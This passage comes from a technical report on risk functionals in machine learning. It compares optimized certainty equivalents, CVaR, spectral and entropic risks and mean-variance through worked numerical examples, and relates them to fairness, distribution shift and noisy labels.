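Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced this formula for portfolio selection in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* and proved it for continuous losses. They extended the theory to discrete distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The 1999 paper writes α for the anchor and β for the confidence level, which is 1 − α in this report's notation. The formula was appealing because it gives CVaR without first finding the quantile the definition depends on, and because an optimiser can search for the portfolio and the anchor together.

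For model A at α = 0.2, the objective is λ plus five times the average amount by which losses exceed λ. At λ = 2, three losses exceed λ, by 1, 2 and 4. The average over all ten losses is 0.7, so the objective is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. At λ = 3, the excesses are 1 and 3, and the objective is 3 + 2 = 5. At λ = 4, only the loss of 6 exceeds λ, by 2, and the objective is again 5, from 4 + 1. At λ = 5, the objective rises to 5.5.

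At α = 0.2, the objective for A is 5 everywhere between 3 and 4. Exactly a fifth of the losses lie above any anchor in that range, so raising the anchor lowers the expected penalty by the same amount. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that the best anchors always form a closed interval whose left end is value-at-risk, here 3. For n equally likely losses, the interval has positive length only when αn is a whole number and the two losses on either side of the tail boundary differ. At α = 0.25, the only best anchor for A is 3. At α = 0.2, an algorithm could stop at λ = 3.7 and give the correct CVaR for A, but anyone who read value-at-risk from the final λ would get the wrong value.

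For α = 0.2, the excess disutility ψ is 4 per unit above the anchor and 1 per unit below it. These rates balance when a fifth of the losses are above the anchor and four fifths are below, so the best anchor is a quantile. With λ = 3, A's losses lie a total of 4 above the anchor and 14 below it, so the average penalty is (16 + 14)/10 = 3. Adding the mean of 2 gives 5.

Giving φ a positive slope below the anchor produces a two-slope disutility:

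φ(t) = κ₂t for t > 0 and κ₁t for t ≤ 0, where 0 ≤ κ₁ < 1 < κ₂.

This is the same as κ₁t + (κ₂ − κ₁) max(t, 0). Putting it into the OCE and taking out the factor 1 − κ₁ gives

ρ_φ(L) = κ₁E[L] + (1 − κ₁) · min over λ of { λ + (κ₂ − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) · E[max(L − λ, 0)] }.

The minimum is CVaR_α with α = (1 − κ₁)/(κ₂ − κ₁), so a two-slope disutility gives a weighted average of the mean and one CVaR. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) proves this result for rewards and suggests that the mixture may be more relevant in practice than the better-known OCEs because it reflects both average and tail performance. For example, the equal mix of the mean and CVaR_0.2 has slopes 0.5 and 3, which are also the two weights in its spectrum.

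### Entropic risk

For the exponential disutility φ(t) = (exp(γt) − 1)/γ, write M for E[exp(γL)]. The objective becomes

λ + (M · exp(−γλ) − 1)/γ.

Its derivative is 1 − M · exp(−γλ), which is zero only at λ = (1/γ) log M. There M · exp(−γλ) equals 1, so the second term vanishes and the minimum is λ itself. The best anchor and the risk therefore both equal (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]. For A at γ = 1, the decision maker pays 3.92 in advance, and the expected disutility of the remainder is zero.

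*Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) notes that the optimized and ordinary certainty equivalents coincide for exponential utility. They usually differ for other functions. For example, squared loss gave a root mean square in the ordinary construction, but a quadratic φ gives mean plus variance in the optimized one.

The zero derivative is an instance of a general condition. When φ is smooth and strictly convex, Hamm and colleagues characterise the best anchor by

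E[φ′(L − λ)] = 1.

Increasing λ slightly raises the first term of λ + E[φ(L − λ)] at rate 1 and lowers the second at rate E[φ′(L − λ)], so E[φ′(L − λ)] = 1 at the optimum. For CVaR, φ has a kink, and the condition becomes the tail-probability rule for quantiles.

### Mean-variance and its monotonicity failure

If φ(t) = t + ct² with c > 0, the excess is ct², so the best anchor is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from the losses, which is their mean. The OCE is therefore E[L] + c·Var(L). Other smooth OCEs are close to this form when losses vary little, because their φ is approximately t + ½φ″(0)t² near 0. Entropic risk is then approximately the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. At γ = 0.1, this approximation gives 2.16 for A, and the exact value is 2.17.

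Heavy tails make the mean-variance approximation unreliable. Hamm and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a Student t-distribution of the same mean and variance, which the approximation cannot distinguish. With a disutility that grows with the fourth power of the loss, the risk was 1.65 for the normal distribution and 5.93 for the t-distribution.

A more serious problem is the lack of monotonicity, already seen in the model that loses 0 or 4. It arises because t + ct² falls until t = −1/(2c) and then rises, so outcomes far better than the anchor are penalized. For example, let c = 1 and consider a fair coin that gives a loss of either 0 or −10, where a negative loss is a gain. The coin has a mean of −5 and a variance of 25, so its risk is −5 + 25 = 20. A sure loss of 0 has a risk of 0, even though it is never better than the coin.

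Model A is affected too. At c = 1, its mean-variance risk is 5.20. If one of its losses falls from 1 to 0, the mean falls to 1.9 but the variance rises from 3.20 to 3.49, so the risk increases to 5.39. The same happens for any loss more than 1/(2c) below the mean, which at c = 1 includes half of A's examples. A learning algorithm could lower the risk by doing slightly worse on any of them.

*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) shows how large the effect can be in investment. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. When the risky asset's gross return in its best state, which has probability 0.1, rises from 1.05 to 3 and nothing else changes, the mean-variance investor cuts the risky holding from 2.08 times wealth to 0.06 times wealth.

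Authors differ on whether mean-variance belongs in the family. Lee and colleagues require φ to be non-decreasing but still list t + ct² among their examples, although it decreases for t below −1/(2c). Blier-Wong and colleagues classify mean-variance as an OCE but not a standard one. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) and *A Reductions Approach* replace the decreasing part of the quadratic with its minimum value, −1/(4c), and call the result mean-variance.

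The name is accurate only if no loss lies more than 1/(2c) below the mean. A's lowest loss is 2 below its mean, so for A the two functionals agree when c is at most 0.25. For B the limit is about 0.42. Above these limits, the truncated version is strictly lower. For A at c = 1 it is 4.22 rather than 5.20, a gap large enough to matter when comparing results between papers.

Maccheroni and colleagues derived an equivalent repair differently. They looked for a monotone functional that agrees with mean-variance wherever mean-variance is monotone, and identified the one closest to it elsewhere. *On the computation of optimal monotone mean variance portfolios* (2012) connects their portfolios with truncated quadratic utility. In terms of losses, their method raises every loss below a certain floor to that floor and then computes mean plus variance. For A at c = 1, the floor is about 2.67. Seven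 of the ten losses move up to it, giving a mean of 3.17 and a variance of 1.05, which again add up to 4.22. Reducing one of A's losses from 1 to 0 now leaves the risk unchanged.

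## Telling which class a criterion belongs to

CVaR is both a spectral risk and an OCE. The truncated quadratic is only an OCE, and the spectrum 2u gives only a spectral risk. The two classes overlap little, and a few calculations are usually enough to tell which class a criterion belongs to.

### The overlap

Spectral risks scale with the losses, so doubling the losses doubles the risk. An OCE need not scale, because φ can more than double when a deviation doubles. *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts, Mao and colleagues, 2021) defines a Bayes risk measure as the minimum over λ of an expected score, where the best λ shifts with the losses, and proves that the only coherent ones are weighted averages of the mean and a single CVaR. A standard OCE with a finite φ is a Bayes risk measure and has every property of a coherent measure except possibly scaling, so any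 that scales is one of these averages.

The reason is easiest to see when φ(x) > x everywhere except at 0. Writing the anchor in the OCE of tL as tλ and dividing by t gives the OCE of L with disutility φ(tx)/t. If the OCE scales with the loss, this disutility gives the same risk as φ. No disutility other than φ gives that risk, so φ(tx) = tφ(x) for every t > 0. Hence φ is a straight line on each side of 0, with slope κ₁ below and κ₂ above.

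This is the two-slope disutility, whose OCE is κ₁E[L] + (1 − κ₁)CVaR_α with α = (1 − κ₁)/(κ₂ − κ₁). Its spectrum follows by adding up the weights. The mean contributes κ₁ at every rank, and the CVaR term contributes (1 − κ₁)/α = κ₂ − κ₁ in the tail:

s(u) = κ₁ for u ≤ 1 − α, and κ₂ for u > 1 − α.

Conversely, any spectrum with two levels gives an OCE whose slopes are those levels. Blier-Wong and colleagues add the limiting case in which φ is infinite above 0. The resulting risk measure mixes the mean with the largest possible loss and has no ordinary spectrum.

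Some members of the overlap don't look like CVaR at first. One is the mean plus c times the mean absolute deviation from the median. The median minimises that deviation, so the criterion is the OCE with φ(t) = t + c|t|, whose slopes are 1 − c and 1 + c. At c = 1 the slopes are 0 and 2, and the criterion is CVaR_0.5, which for A is 2.0 + 1.4 = 3.4. At c = 0.5 it is an equal mix of the mean and CVaR_0.5. Above c = 1 the lower slope is negative, so the criterion is no longer monotone or spectral, but it still scales with the loss and is still an OCE in the wider sense.

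### Doubling the losses and counting the weights

The quickest test is to double the losses, because a spectral risk measure then doubles too. For model A, entropic risk at γ = 1 rises from 3.92 to 9.72 rather than 7.84, and mean-variance at c = 1 rises from 5.20 to 16.80 rather than 10.40. One such failure shows that a criterion is not spectral.

If the criterion passes and its rank weights are known, the next step is to count the levels of its spectrum. The spectrum 2u has a different value at every rank, so it does not give an OCE. The exponential spectrum and the extremiles with r > 1 do not give one either. Sample weights can show an extra level, because the bin that contains the jump gets an intermediate weight. On ten losses, CVaR_0.25 has weight 0.4 on the two largest, 0.2 on the third largest and 0 on the rest, although its spectrum has only two levels.

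A criterion can pass the doubling test and still be neither a spectral risk nor a standard OCE. The earlier example, a maximum of two spectral risks, passes the test but is not comonotonically additive, so it is not spectral. It is not a standard OCE either, because any standard OCE that passes the test and is finite for bounded losses is a mixture of the mean with either one CVaR or the largest loss, and all such mixtures are comonotonically additive.

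### Fair-coin compensation

These tests rely on scaling, so they cannot distinguish OCEs from other criteria that do not scale. In November 2026, Blier-Wong and colleagues characterised OCEs directly, using an axiom they call fair-coin compensation.

Suppose two firms must each take over one of two models, with losses L and L′, and a fair coin decides which firm gets which. The firms can agree in advance that whoever gets the first model pays an amount a to the other. If a is negative, the payment goes the other way. Each firm then faces a loss of L + a or L′ − a, with probability 1/2 each. Under the axiom, the best choice of a brings each firm's risk down to the average of the two models' separate risks, (ρ(L) + ρ(L′))/2.

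Every OCE satisfies this. With anchor λ, a firm's expected cost is

λ + ½E[φ(L + a − λ)] + ½E[φ(L′ − a − λ)].

Let λ₁ = λ − a and λ₂ = λ + a. The cost becomes ½(λ₁ + E[φ(L − λ₁)]) + ½(λ₂ + E[φ(L′ − λ₂)]). The two anchors can be chosen separately, so the minimum is the average of the OCEs of L and L′. The best payment is (λ₂ − λ₁)/2, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the best anchors.

For models A and B under entropic risk at γ = 1, the anchors are the risks themselves, 3.92 and 2.37, so the firm that gets A should receive 0.77. Under mean-variance, the anchors are the means, 2.0 and 2.2, so the firm that gets A should pay 0.1.

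An average of two CVaRs at different levels usually fails because each CVaR has its own anchors and may need a different payment. Consider the average of CVaR_0.1 and CVaR_0.5:

- For CVaR_0.1 the best anchors are anything from 4 to 6 for A, and 3 for B. The firm that gets A must receive between 0.5 and 1.5.
- For CVaR_0.5 they are anything from 1 to 2 for A, and 2 for B. The firm that gets A must pay between 0 and 0.5.

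No single payment works for both CVaRs. Their average is 4.70 for A and 2.80 for B, so the axiom requires a risk of 3.75 for each firm. The best available payment, 0.5 to the firm that gets A, leaves each firm with a risk of 3.85. Blier-Wong and colleagues use a smaller example, with a sure loss of 0 and a loss that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. CVaR_0.5 meets the axiom with a payment of 1/2 and CVaR_0.25 with a payment of 1, but their average misses the target by at least 1/12 per participant, whatever the payment.

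Mixing a CVaR with the mean avoids this problem because every anchor is optimal for the mean. The spectrum 2u, which mixes CVaRs at every level, fails. Its risks for A and B average 2.73, but each firm's risk is 2.78 even with the best payment.

Value-at-risk fails in the opposite direction. At α = 0.5, a sure loss of 0 has a value-at-risk of 0, and a loss that is 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0 has a value-at-risk of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.375, so the value-at-risk is 0, below the required 1/2, without any payment.

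A functional on bounded losses is an OCE in the wider sense if and only if it satisfies fair-coin compensation, normalization and strong risk aversion. Normalization means that a sure loss of c has risk c. Strong risk aversion means that spreading a loss out without changing its mean never lowers its risk. Spectral risks also satisfy normalization and strong risk aversion, so fair-coin compensation separates the classes.

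Further requirements single out the familiar members:

| Added to the three axioms | What remains |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Standard OCEs |
| Monotonicity and scaling | Mixtures of the mean with one CVaR or with the largest loss |
| Monotonicity, scaling and prudence | CVaR_α with α < 1, or the largest loss |
| Monotonicity and fair-coin independence | Entropic risk, or the mean |
| Equal-mean randomization | Mean plus a multiple of the variance, or the mean |

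A risk measure is prudent if, whenever a sequence of losses converges almost surely, the risk of the limit is at most the limit inferior of their risks. The mean is not prudent because of rare, enormous gains. For example, losses that equal −n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise can converge almost surely to 0, but their means are all −1. The gain has no effect on CVaR_α once its probability is below 1 − α.

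Fair-coin independence means that the ranking of two losses does not change when a coin toss mixes each of them with the same third loss. CVaR_0.2 is 5 for A and 3 for B, so it ranks B ahead. If each is mixed with a sure loss of 10, both have a CVaR_0.2 of 10 and they tie. Entropic risk keeps the ranking because the mixing happens inside the logarithm, where the third loss adds the same amount to both.

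A criterion satisfies equal-mean randomization if a coin toss between two losses with the same mean, with no payment, has a risk no higher than the average of their two risks. Mean-variance satisfies this because its anchor is the mean, so two losses with equal means need no payment. Only the mean satisfies both this property and monotonicity, so no repair of mean-variance's monotonicity failure can keep this property.

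### Worst-case reweightings

Both families can also be written as the highest average loss under some reweighting of the data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses this formulation, minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the one that produced the data.

For a spectral risk with weights w₁, …, wₙ on the ranked losses, the permitted reweightings are all assignments of these weights to examples and all averages of such assignments. The worst one gives the largest weight to the largest loss, and so on down the ranking, which produces the original rank-weighted sum. Equivalently, for every k, no k examples may together get more than the sum of the k largest weights. Under the spectrum 2u with ten examples, no example can have more than 0.19 of the weight, no pair more than 0.36 and no three more than 0.51.

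An OCE puts a price on reweighting instead. Let Q be the factor by which an example's probability is multiplied, so that Q averages 1. The dual form is

ρ_φ(L) = sup over Q of { E[QL] − E[φ*(Q)] },

where φ* is the convex conjugate of φ. To see why, note that φ(x) ≥ xz − φ*(z) for every x and z. Put x = L − λ and z = Q and take expectations. Since E[Q] = 1, λ cancels, and every permitted Q gives a lower bound on the OCE. For smooth φ the bound is tight at Q = φ′(L − λ), with λ the best anchor. The condition for the best anchor, E[φ′(L − λ)] = 1, is what makes this Q average 1.

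The penalty E[φ*(Q)] is a φ-divergence, which measures how far the reweighted distribution is from the original. Ben-Tal and Teboulle showed this in 2007. For entropic risk, φ*(z) = (z log z − z + 1)/γ, and the penalty is the relative entropy divided by γ. For CVaR_α, φ* is 0 between 0 and 1/α and infinite elsewhere, so reweighting incurs no penalty as long as the density is at most 1/α. Restricting the distribution to any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population satisfies this bound, so the group's average loss is at most CVaR_α.

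The table gives the worst-case weight on each of A's examples. Where losses are tied, it shows the average of their weights.

| Loss | Mean | Spectrum 2u | CVaR_0.2 | Entropic, γ = 1 | Mean-variance, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two examples) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.30 |
| 1 (three examples) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| 2 (two examples) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
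| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.109 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.802 | 0.90 |
| Reweighted mean | 2.00 | 2.96 | 5.00 | 5.44 | 8.40 |
| Charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 3.20 |
| Risk | 2.00 | 2.96 | 5.00 | 3.92 | 5.20 |

If the largest loss rises from 6 to 7, its weight stays at 0.19 under 2u and 0.50 under CVaR_0.2, but rises from 0.80 to 0.92 under entropic risk. The negative weights in the last column arise because mean-variance is not monotone.

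This representation also shows the overlap between the classes. A two-slope disutility allows any Q between κ₁ and κ₂ without penalty, so the only restrictions are on single examples. Under 2u, the restrictions on pairs and larger groups do not follow from those on single examples. Blier-Wong and colleagues use the same representation to prove the harder half of their theorem. Fair-coin compensation makes the penalty on a coin-toss mixture of two reweightings equal to the average of their penalties. From this they derive that the penalty is a sum over examples, as in an OCE.

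In DRO terms, a spectral risk is a worst case over a fixed set. An OCE is usually a penalised version of the same idea, which is easy to confuse with the common DRO method of allowing every distribution within a set divergence ε of the data. Holland and Tanabe give the formula for relative entropy:

inf over γ > 0 of { ε/γ + (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] }.

They point out that minimising the worst-case mean over models is not in general equivalent to minimising entropic risk at any fixed γ, because the best γ changes with the model. With relative entropy limited to ε = 1.52, the best γ for A is 1 and its worst-case mean is 5.44. Putting all of B's weight on its three losses of 3 gives a relative entropy of log(10/3) ≈ 1.20, which is within the limit. B's worst-case mean is therefore 3, which is approached as γ grows without limit.

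This divergence-ball criterion scales with the losses but belongs to neither class. Only one reweighting within the ball gives A's worst case, and it puts some weight on examples where B's loss is below 3. So when A and B rank the examples alike, the criterion for their summed losses is below 5.44 + 3, which violates comonotonic additivity. Other divergence balls produce formulas that look even more like an OCE. For the Cressie–Read family of divergences, Holland and Tanabe show that the risk is the minimum over λ of λ plus a constant times (E[max(L − λ, 0)^k])^(1/k), with k > 1. The outer root makes the criterion scale with the losses but takes it out of the OCE class.

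### Distortion, L-risk, prospect-theory and Hölder risks

The names in the literature are less tidy than the mathematics. A distortion risk measure of a non-negative loss is usually written in terms of tail probabilities:

ρ(L) = ∫ g(P(L > r)) dr, with r running from 0 to infinity,

where g is non-decreasing with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. On a sample, g(k/n) is the total weight on the k largest losses, and for smooth g the weight function is s(u) = g′(1 − u). The measure is spectral when g is concave. The spectrum 2u corresponds to g(t) = 2t − t², and CVaR_α to the smaller of t/α and 1. Value-at-risk corresponds to a g that jumps from 0 to 1 at t = α. Embrechts and colleagues use "Choquet" for monotone measures that shift with constants and are comonotonically additive. The law-invariant ones are the distortion risk measures, and those that are also coherent are the spectral ones.

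The term "L-risk" comes from L-estimates, which in statistics are weighted sums of ranked observations. Holland and Tanabe describe two population versions, the integral of W(u)q(u) for a weight function W, and E[W(F(L))·L]. The two agree when the distribution function is invertible, but not when losses are tied. With W(u) = 2u, A has a value of 2.96 under the first version and 3.26 under the second. The second version also gives a sure loss of 1 a value of 2, because F(1) = 1 and W(1) = 2.

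Cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge gambles, measures outcomes from a reference point, passes them through a value function and distorts their probabilities. Liu and colleagues list the resulting risks, along with the mean and CVaR, under "spectral risks (L-risks or rank-weighted risks)". They are generally not spectral in Acerbi's sense, which requires non-decreasing rank weights. In the original theory, people overweight unlikely extremes, good and bad, so the rank weights are high at both ends and low in the middle. Holland and Tanabe describe the opposite pattern, with small probabilities underweighted, which would put the peak in the middle.

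Liu and colleagues' measurements confirm that one of their prospect-theory risks is not spectral. A spectral risk is never below the mean loss, but this risk was lower than the mean for four of the five classifiers they assessed, all trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. For the network ResNet-18, the risk was 1.225 and the mean loss was 1.247.

Even the term "distortion risk" fits prospect-theory risks only in special cases. Holland and Tanabe obtain a rank weighting by leaving the losses untransformed. If the theory weights gains and losses with different functions, the rank at which one function replaces the other depends on how many losses fall below the reference point, so the weights are no longer a fixed function of rank.

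The same table of classifiers shows a second way that names can mislead. It includes a CVaR at level 0.05, described as the mean of the worst 5 per cent of losses, but for all five models the value equals the mean loss divided by 0.95, to within rounding. The mean of the worst 95 per cent would have this value if the remaining losses were close to zero, so the calculation probably used the other convention, in which level 0.05 refers to the worst 95 per cent.

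The broadest name is "Hölder risk", which Liu and colleagues introduced for functionals that change little when the loss distribution changes little. A risk functional is Hölder if there are constants K and p > 0 such that

|ρ(F) − ρ(G)| ≤ K·d(F, G)^p

for all loss distributions F and G under consideration, where d is typically the largest vertical gap between the two distribution functions. For losses between 0 and D, CVaR_α satisfies this with p = 1 and K = D/α. Liu and colleagues place distortion risks with a g of bounded slope in this class, along with prospect-theory risks, variance, spectral risks and OCEs, all for bounded losses.

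The last two are included only with a qualification. When the spectrum is unbounded, as it is for g(t) = √t, the inequality holds only with a smaller exponent, here p = 1/2. The largest possible loss, which is a standard OCE with an infinite φ, is not Hölder at all. Raising the loss from 0 to 1 on a fraction ε of examples moves the distribution function by only ε but raises the largest loss by 1, however small ε is.

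## Choosing a risk functional and its level

Model A has the lower mean loss, and model B has the lower CVaR_α for every α below 0.85. To choose between them, we need a reason to prefer one functional to another. Some reasons come from theories of how a rational person should treat risk, and others from what the model is for.

### Two theories of rational risk aversion

Expected utility theory transforms outcomes, so a person with disutility v ranks random losses by E[v(L)]. The theory rests on the independence axiom: anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability w and Z otherwise to the same lottery with Y in place of X. Expected disutility satisfies the axiom because Z adds the same amount, (1 − w)E[v(Z)], to both lotteries.

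Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice (1987) transforms probabilities and leaves outcomes unchanged. Under its axiom, which mixes the losses themselves, anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers wX + (1 − w)Z to wY + (1 − w)Z, provided that the three losses are comonotone. *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures* (Wächter and Mazzoni, 2010) omits this condition, but the axiom needs it. Suppose a person cares only about the larger loss on two equally likely examples, and so prefers losses of 0 and 2 to losses of 2.2 and 0. Averaging each pair with a Z of 0 and 2 gives 0 and 2 for the first pair and 1.1 and 1 for the second, which reverses the preference because Z hedges the second pair. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) explains that comonotone losses offer no such hedge.

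Wächter and Mazzoni connect spectral risk measures to the dual theory by asking how much an insurer must receive to take on a loss. If the insurer is risk-averse and follows the dual theory, this amount is a spectral risk measure of the loss, and every spectral risk measure arises in this way.

An example that Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows why someone might give up independence. Many people prefer a sure 1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Replacing an 89 per cent chance of 1 million with nothing in both options of the first choice gives the second, so holding both preferences is inconsistent with independence. The extremile with r = 3 is consistent with both. For gains, it values a gamble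 at the expected value of the smallest of three draws. The first gamble is then worth about 974,000, less than the sure million, while the 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 5,000 and the 11 per cent chance of 1 million is worth 1,331.

OCEs have a looser connection to expected utility. With the anchor fixed, an OCE is an expected disutility, but the best anchor depends on the distribution. Blier-Wong and colleagues relate this to Todd Sarver's theory of mixture-averse preferences, in which a person evaluates each lottery with the most favourable of several utility functions. In a standard OCE, these functions are shifted copies of one another. Entropic risk satisfies independence, but most OCEs do not. Blier-Wong and colleagues also show that the mean is the only standard OCE that satisfies both fair-coin independence and scaling, so a risk-averse user of OCEs has to choose between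 these two properties.

The mean is the only spectral risk measure that ranks losses as expected utility does. A spectral risk measure assigns a sure loss of c the value c, so if the rankings agreed, it would have to equal the ordinary certainty equivalent. Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the risk, so the disutility must be exponential or linear. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant, which leaves only linear disutility. A later version of Wächter and Mazzoni's work proposed a procedure for linking the two theories. A reply with the same title, *Consistent modeling of risk averse behavior with spectral risk measures*, found that the procedure violates the axioms and that general consistency is impossible.

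Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, transforms both outcomes and probabilities. It evaluates a loss L by ∫ s(u) v(q(u)) du. Comonotonic additivity holds for the transformed losses v(L), but holds for L itself only if v is linear.

A defender of expected loss can accept risk aversion but argue that the loss function should express it, by penalising large losses disproportionately. For example, minimising E[exp(γL)] selects the same model as minimising entropic risk, because the logarithm does not change the ranking. Spectral risks cannot be rewritten as the expectation of a transformed loss, because the weight of a loss depends on the model's other losses. Under CVaR_0.2, a loss of 3 has zero weight in model A but positive weight in model B. The defender considers this a defect, because the weight given to one person's harm should not depend on how the model treats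 other people. The defender also regards the Allais choices as mistakes that a learning algorithm need not copy.

This defence is strong when ℓ measures actual harm and the test population is known. Liu and colleagues also call expected loss a reasonable default. The practical arguments below mostly concern uncertainty about the population, which transforming the loss cannot remove.

### An unrecorded minority

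Take an unrecorded minority that makes up a fraction α of the population. For any anchor λ, its average loss is at most

λ + E_minority[max(L − λ, 0)] ≤ λ + (1/α) E[max(L − λ, 0)].

The inequality holds because the minority contributes α · E_minority[max(L − λ, 0)] to the population average and everyone else contributes at least zero. Minimising the right-hand side over λ gives CVaR_α. The bound covers groups that make up at least a fraction α of the population but not smaller ones, although Liu and colleagues describe the protected subsets as having size "up to α". For instance, A's worst single example has a loss of 6, above its CVaR_0.2 of 5.

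The bound can be very loose. Only one of the 45 possible pairs of A's examples has an average loss of 5, and the average over all pairs is 2. Random label errors make it looser still. Suppose annotators flip 10 per cent of labels at random and a classifier predicts every true label correctly. Its measured error rate is about 10 per cent in every large group defined by the features, but its CVaR_0.1 is 1, because the worst tenth consists entirely of mislabelled examples.

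Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, remove this noise by replacing each loss with its expected value given the features X, then minimising the CVaR of E[L | X]. In the label-flipping example, E[L | X] is 0.1 everywhere, so the new bound is 0.1 instead of 1.

E[L | X] is unknown. Several independent labels for the same features would allow a direct estimate, but these are unavailable when the features describe a unique individual. Duchi and colleagues instead assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the features and minimise an upper bound. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features and a quadratic version of the bound, the guaranteed estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/11), where n is the sample size, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. They found that the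 method performed better in practice, including low losses on difficult subpopulations in tasks on text similarity, wine quality and recidivism.

The method also assumes that the relation between features and labels is the same in every group. This assumption fails in Liu and colleagues' example. Duchi and colleagues describe predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where unrecorded income or location could make the relation differ by race. They extend their bound to allow limited differences in this relation. Without a credible limit on those differences, CVaR of the raw losses is safer, though pessimistic.

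### Fairness between recorded groups

If the data record groups, one can apply a risk functional to the groups' average losses. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) defines fairness as commensurate expected losses across groups and uses CVaR as a convex training objective.

For example, suppose A's ten examples come from five groups of two, with losses (0, 6), (0, 4), (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 2). The group averages are 3, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Their CVaR_0.2 is 3, compared with 5 for the individual losses, because averaging removes the variation within groups. When α is small enough, the criterion becomes the worst group's average.

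Requiring exactly equal group averages is different, and it can do harm. A model whose five groups all average 3 meets this requirement and A does not, even though A is no worse for any group. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) argues that where quality of service is paramount, as in healthcare, models should be as close to fair as possible without unnecessary harm. CVaR_0.2 of the group averages is 3 for both models, so it neither rewards nor penalises levelling down. Adding some weight on the mean breaks the tie in A's favour.

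*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) connects fairness to risk through a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a decision system before they know whose place they will occupy. The distribution of outcomes across society then becomes a lottery, and aversion to risk becomes aversion to inequality. Under the spectrum 2u, the risk equals the mean loss times one plus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, which is 0.48 for A and 0.14 for B. The thought experiment does not determine how risk-averse people should be, and the economist John Harsanyi used a similar one to argue for maximising average utility.

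### Distribution shift

The argument for hidden minorities also applies when the mix of cases changes between training and use. If no kind of case becomes more than M times as common, the expected loss after the change is at most CVaR_α with α = 1/M. The worst-case reweighting in entropic risk gives a similar guarantee, in which the new expected loss is at most the entropic risk plus 1/γ times the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the training distribution. For a group that makes up a fraction α of the training distribution, this relative entropy is log(1/α). At α = 0.2 and γ = 1, the group's expected loss under A is therefore at most 3.92 + 1.61 = 5.53, slightly looser than the bound of 5 from CVaR.

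These guarantees also cover shifts that nobody expects. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) examines a medical example in which the shift alters how often doctors test healthy and sick patients. When α is below 0.27, doctors in the worst case test every healthy patient and no sick patients. A model trained against that possibility may sacrifice accuracy for no benefit. The paper instead proposes describing plausible shifts with a few parameters and searching only among those. Duchi and colleagues offer a simpler restriction by letting only selected variables shift, such as the geographic origin of images.

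### Noisy labels and inverted OCEs

A high loss can mean that the model performs poorly for someone or that the label is wrong. CVaR_0.2 gives an example in the tail up to five times its ordinary weight, so it emphasizes label errors if they produce the largest losses.

Lee and colleagues define inverted OCEs for the opposite strategy of favouring examples with low losses. An inverted OCE is the negative of the OCE of −L:

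−ρ_φ(−L) = max over λ of { λ − E[φ(λ − L)] }.

It equals the mean minus the smallest expected penalty for spread, so it is never above the mean.

With φ(t) = max(t, 0)/α and α = k/n, the inverted OCE on n losses is the average of the k smallest. Raising λ adds 1 to the slope of the objective and subtracts 1/k for each loss below λ. The objective therefore stops rising at the k-th smallest loss, L₍ₖ₎, where its value is

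L₍ₖ₎ − (1/k) Σ (L₍ₖ₎ − L₍ᵢ₎) = (1/k) Σ L₍ᵢ₎, with i running from 1 to k.

For k = 8, this is 1.25 for A and 2.0 for B. A's advantage grows from 0.2 under the mean to 0.75, because the criterion discards the losses of 4 and 6. Lee and colleagues cite an existing method for noisy labels that trains two models together, each selecting low-loss examples for the other. They also describe a softer version that keeps some weight on the high losses.

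The influence function measures robustness as the rate at which a functional changes when examples with loss z replace a small fraction of the data. The formula for CVaR assumes a continuous loss distribution.

| Functional | Influence of loss z | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | z − E[L] | None |
| Inverted entropic | (1/γ)(1 − exp(−γz)/E[exp(−γL)]) | 1/γ |
| Inverted mean-variance | z − E[L] + c·Var(L) − c(z − E[L])² | 1/(4c) + c·Var(L) |
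| Inverted CVaR_α | (1/α)(E[max(q(α) − L, 0)] − max(q(α) − z, 0)) | (1/α)E[max(q(α) − L, 0)] |

Lee and colleagues give a looser limit for mean-variance, with 3/(4c) instead of 1/(4c). They conclude that the inverted functionals are more robust than the mean, whose influence grows without limit.

That conclusion needs a qualification for inverted mean-variance, whose influence has no lower limit. For A at c = 1, a loss of 600 has an influence of 598 on the mean and about −357,000 on the inverted mean-variance, so a single very large loss can make a model look excellent. The other two inverted functionals avoid this problem when losses are non-negative, because their influence is bounded above and below.

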